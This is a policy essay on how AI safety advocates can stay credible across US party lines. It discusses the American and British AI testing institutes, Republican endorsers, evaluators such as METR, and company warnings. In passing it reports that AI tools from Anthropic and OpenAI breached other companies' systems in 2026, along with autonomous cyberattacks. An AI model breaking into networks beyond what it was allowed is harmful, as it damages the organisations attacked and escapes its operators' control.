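Britain's AI Security Institute shows what its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, might have become. The British institute's budget is six to eight times as large, depending on whether the comparison counts a loan the American centre received. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents on their recent models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. A Conservative government founded the British institute, and Labour kept it after winning power in 2024, though Labour replaced "safety" in its name with "security".

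The American centre had almost none of the protections that helped other expert bodies. No statute established it, officials could remove its head at will, and Congress set its budget each year. Unlike the Congressional Budget Office, it produced nothing that legislators needed every week. The administration could therefore silence it without asking Congress, just as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced the vaccine advisers without asking Congress.

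Congress may still protect the centre. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write it into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, Roll Call (2026) reported. The Republican chairman, Brian Babin, wanted more. The $20 million is about the size of the federal gun research budget, which also survived partly because it was too small to attract attention. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but unless it also required the centre to publish its findings, a hostile administration could keep the centre open and withhold the results.

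According to ABC News, some people think the centre's closer ties to the White House might bring it more money and prominence. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also had direct access to presidents. That access helped when a president wanted arms control, but it did not protect the agency when a president was ready to trade it away.

### What a Republican endorser would want

The most useful endorser is someone sceptics expect to reject a bad deal. Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis are valuable allies on AI, but all three have criticised technology companies for years, so Republicans who side with the industry learn little from their support. They would learn more from the support of a Republican who wants fast AI development.

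Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina comes close to this. On 26 June he wrote to the two White House officials overseeing the testing centre and asked them to let it publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). His argument was about competition. The centre had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. His letter did not mention the danger of losing control of AI.

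The letter has not had much effect. More than four months later, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing. The centre's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. Findings about foreign rivals are apparently easier to release than findings about American companies. The page also lists opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments among the centre's duties. This language may reassure Republicans, as the Dickey Amendment did for gun research, by making it harder to accuse the centre of campaigning for strict rules.

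Advocates who spend a year repeating Budd's argument that testing keeps the United States ahead of China will find it harder to ask for a pause later, because endorsers who support testing for that reason have no reason to support slowing down. Similarly, arms controllers who had praised Obama's spending on nuclear weapons struggled to object to the cost.

Passing a bill would require larger concessions. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million for the centre. It would also require the leading developers to have a licensed outside auditor, though not to follow the auditor's advice. In return, the draft would override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. That concession would weaken the safety rules themselves, as Clinton's exemptions weakened his energy tax.

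Leicht favours the trade, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, because it would start building a federal system now, and waiting for a better bill from Democrats could waste valuable time. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms and signalled strong opposition, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical as well. This is direct evidence that partisanship makes a deal on AI harder to reach, and in this case much of the resistance came from the party friendlier to regulation. With the elections over, Democrats have less reason to deny Republicans a success, but more hope of passing their own bill.

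National security officials are the other obvious endorsers, but their support would probably come with secrecy. An order that Trump signed on 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to run classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The administration finished a voluntary testing framework in August (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*) but had not released it weeks later (CBS News 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It later refused to hand over key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Secret tests may still prevent harm, but they cannot help a senator defend a vote, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted on the results.

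### Evaluators who do not campaign

Independent evaluators can publish when a government agency cannot. METR, a non-profit, measures how well AI systems complete long tasks by themselves and looks for signs of dangerous behaviour. It is one of the clearest examples of technical neutrality in AI because it publishes its findings and leaves campaigning to others.

METR has published results that are awkward for both sides. It is best known for showing that the length of task AI can complete has doubled every few months, which advocates cite as a reason to hurry. In 2025 it also reported an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they had expected to be faster. People who thought AI was overhyped quoted that result widely. The Congressional Budget Office built its reputation in a similar way, by publishing results that were awkward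 for both parties.

METR is more exposed than the Budget Office in other respects. It needs companies to let it test their systems, often before release, and a company can decline. Its founder and many other evaluators used to work at AI companies. A law requiring outside audits would give evaluators a secure role, but it would have to specify who chooses and pays them, since an auditor who depends on a client's goodwill has a reason to be lenient.

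It is unclear how much neutrality would reassure Republicans. The gun research case suggests that senators want a legal restriction they can cite, but no law stops a private evaluator from lobbying next year. Open partisanship damaged trust in the experiments on scientists, but none of those experiments involved AI evaluators.

### Warnings from companies that profit

Oil companies denied or played down climate change, and tobacco companies did the same with the link between smoking and cancer. By contrast, some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies building it. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, said in a survey of AI safety specialists that if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people very worried about climate change, you might suspect something had gone wrong.

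AI companies that warn of danger face an unusual credibility gap. A listener may think they would give the warning whatever the facts, because it makes their products sound powerful and, if Sacks is right about regulatory capture, the resulting rules would benefit them. This suspicion predates the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, JD Vance, then a senator, accused big technology companies in 2024 of overstating AI risks to justify rules that would stifle competition.

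Company statements are more convincing when making them could hurt the company. In late July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to Rozen. No company gains much from admitting that. A call for the whole industry to slow down does a company no harm until somebody acts on it. The same was true of ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax that it did not expect Congress to pass.

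Employees can also show that their concerns are sincere by giving something up when they resign. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. A sceptic would find it hard to explain that choice as marketing. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. Resignations are less convincing when the person moves to an advocacy group, because the audience may see a change of employer instead of a sacrifice. They also remove cautious people from the companies. No study has measured how Republican voters or legislators respond to such resignations.

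Company ties have already done harm in one case. Transformer attributes Burns's removal from the testing centre partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. The centre needs people who understand advanced models, and most of them have worked for the companies that make the models. Hiring from several companies and setting long disclosure periods would help a little, but no rule can produce many experts with no connection to the industry.

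Concentrated funding creates a related weakness. The foundation Coefficient Giving, one of the largest donors to AI safety, is also the main funder of Transformer, which reports on much of this debate and discloses the link. Anthropic's gifts to Public First are harder to explain to outsiders. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* notes that $20 million from the company was legally restricted to education and could not pay for election campaigns, but few voters will notice that distinction. The prison reform campaign also depended on a few foundations, but they had given conservatives years to build their own case before the issue became prominent.

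### Early alarms and changing deadlines

Advocates also lose credibility when they seem to have been wrong. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, because the company feared misuse. It released the model nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. People still cite the episode as a false alarm. The general concern proved reasonable, since AI systems were breaking into companies by 2026, but people who remember GPT-2 may discount the next warning.

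Tying a campaign to a date is especially risky. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how climate campaigners led people to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, then had to explain that the fight was not lost when 2024 became the first full year above it. It warns of the same danger in arguments about when AI will match human abilities, and recommends preparations that would be useful whenever that happens. Safety tests and incident reports are examples. A law that applied only above a fixed level of computing power would be harder to keep useful because, as Leicht points out, such thresholds go out of date.

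The argument for caution about predicting dates relies on analogy. None of this evidence measures how much trust advocates lose when a forecast proves wrong, and climate scientists kept most of the public's confidence despite some poor predictions by campaigners. Advocates can still reduce the risk with little effort by saying in advance what they expect to see and what would change their minds.

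The pace of AI also makes several older strategies difficult to copy. Sentencing reformers took 11 years to get from reform in Texas to a federal law. The Office of Technology Assessment usually needed at least 18 months for a study, by which time developers would have replaced the models it described. Advocates who expect dangerous systems within a few years cannot wait that long. They need relationships with Republican officials before the next emergency, just as health departments needed them before March 2020.

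An emergency alone may not be enough. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes proposals that legislators from both parties floated after the breaches of July 2026, but by early December Congress had passed no safety law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that a frightening incident might suddenly create interest in strengthening the testing centre. Gun research regained its funding after such an incident, the Parkland shooting, but only once a new House majority was ready with a specific request.

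Public attention can help or hurt AI safety advocates, depending on the policy. Prison reform and gun research advanced while few voters were watching, but the AI industry's campaign spending has made AI more visible, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted. Quiet bargaining still suits the testing centre's budget. A law that binds the largest companies will attract attention whatever advocates do, so Garrison's advice to use public pressure looks more promising there.

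### When a party owns the warning

In the vaccine experiments, corrections worked only when they came from a person's own side. This is the clearest reason to fear that people will stop believing warnings once they become tied to one party. Whether the same applies to AI is unknown. Most Republican voters already agree with the proposed AI safeguards, which is an advantage that vaccine advice lacked. But a parent can ask a trusted doctor about a vaccine, while hardly anybody knows an expert on AI.

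The term an advocate uses for AI can now signal to officials which political side the advocate is on. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that Trump had signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump has since called anyone who does not use the new term "the enemy", though some agencies still write "AI".

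The order has also made one of the advocates' main demands ambiguous. When Bannon and others called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence, they meant systems far beyond human ability. In the government's new vocabulary, the same demand could mean a ban on every chatbot. Advocates can avoid both problems by naming the ability that worries them, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. That wording isn't tied to a party, and an evaluator can test whether a model has the ability.
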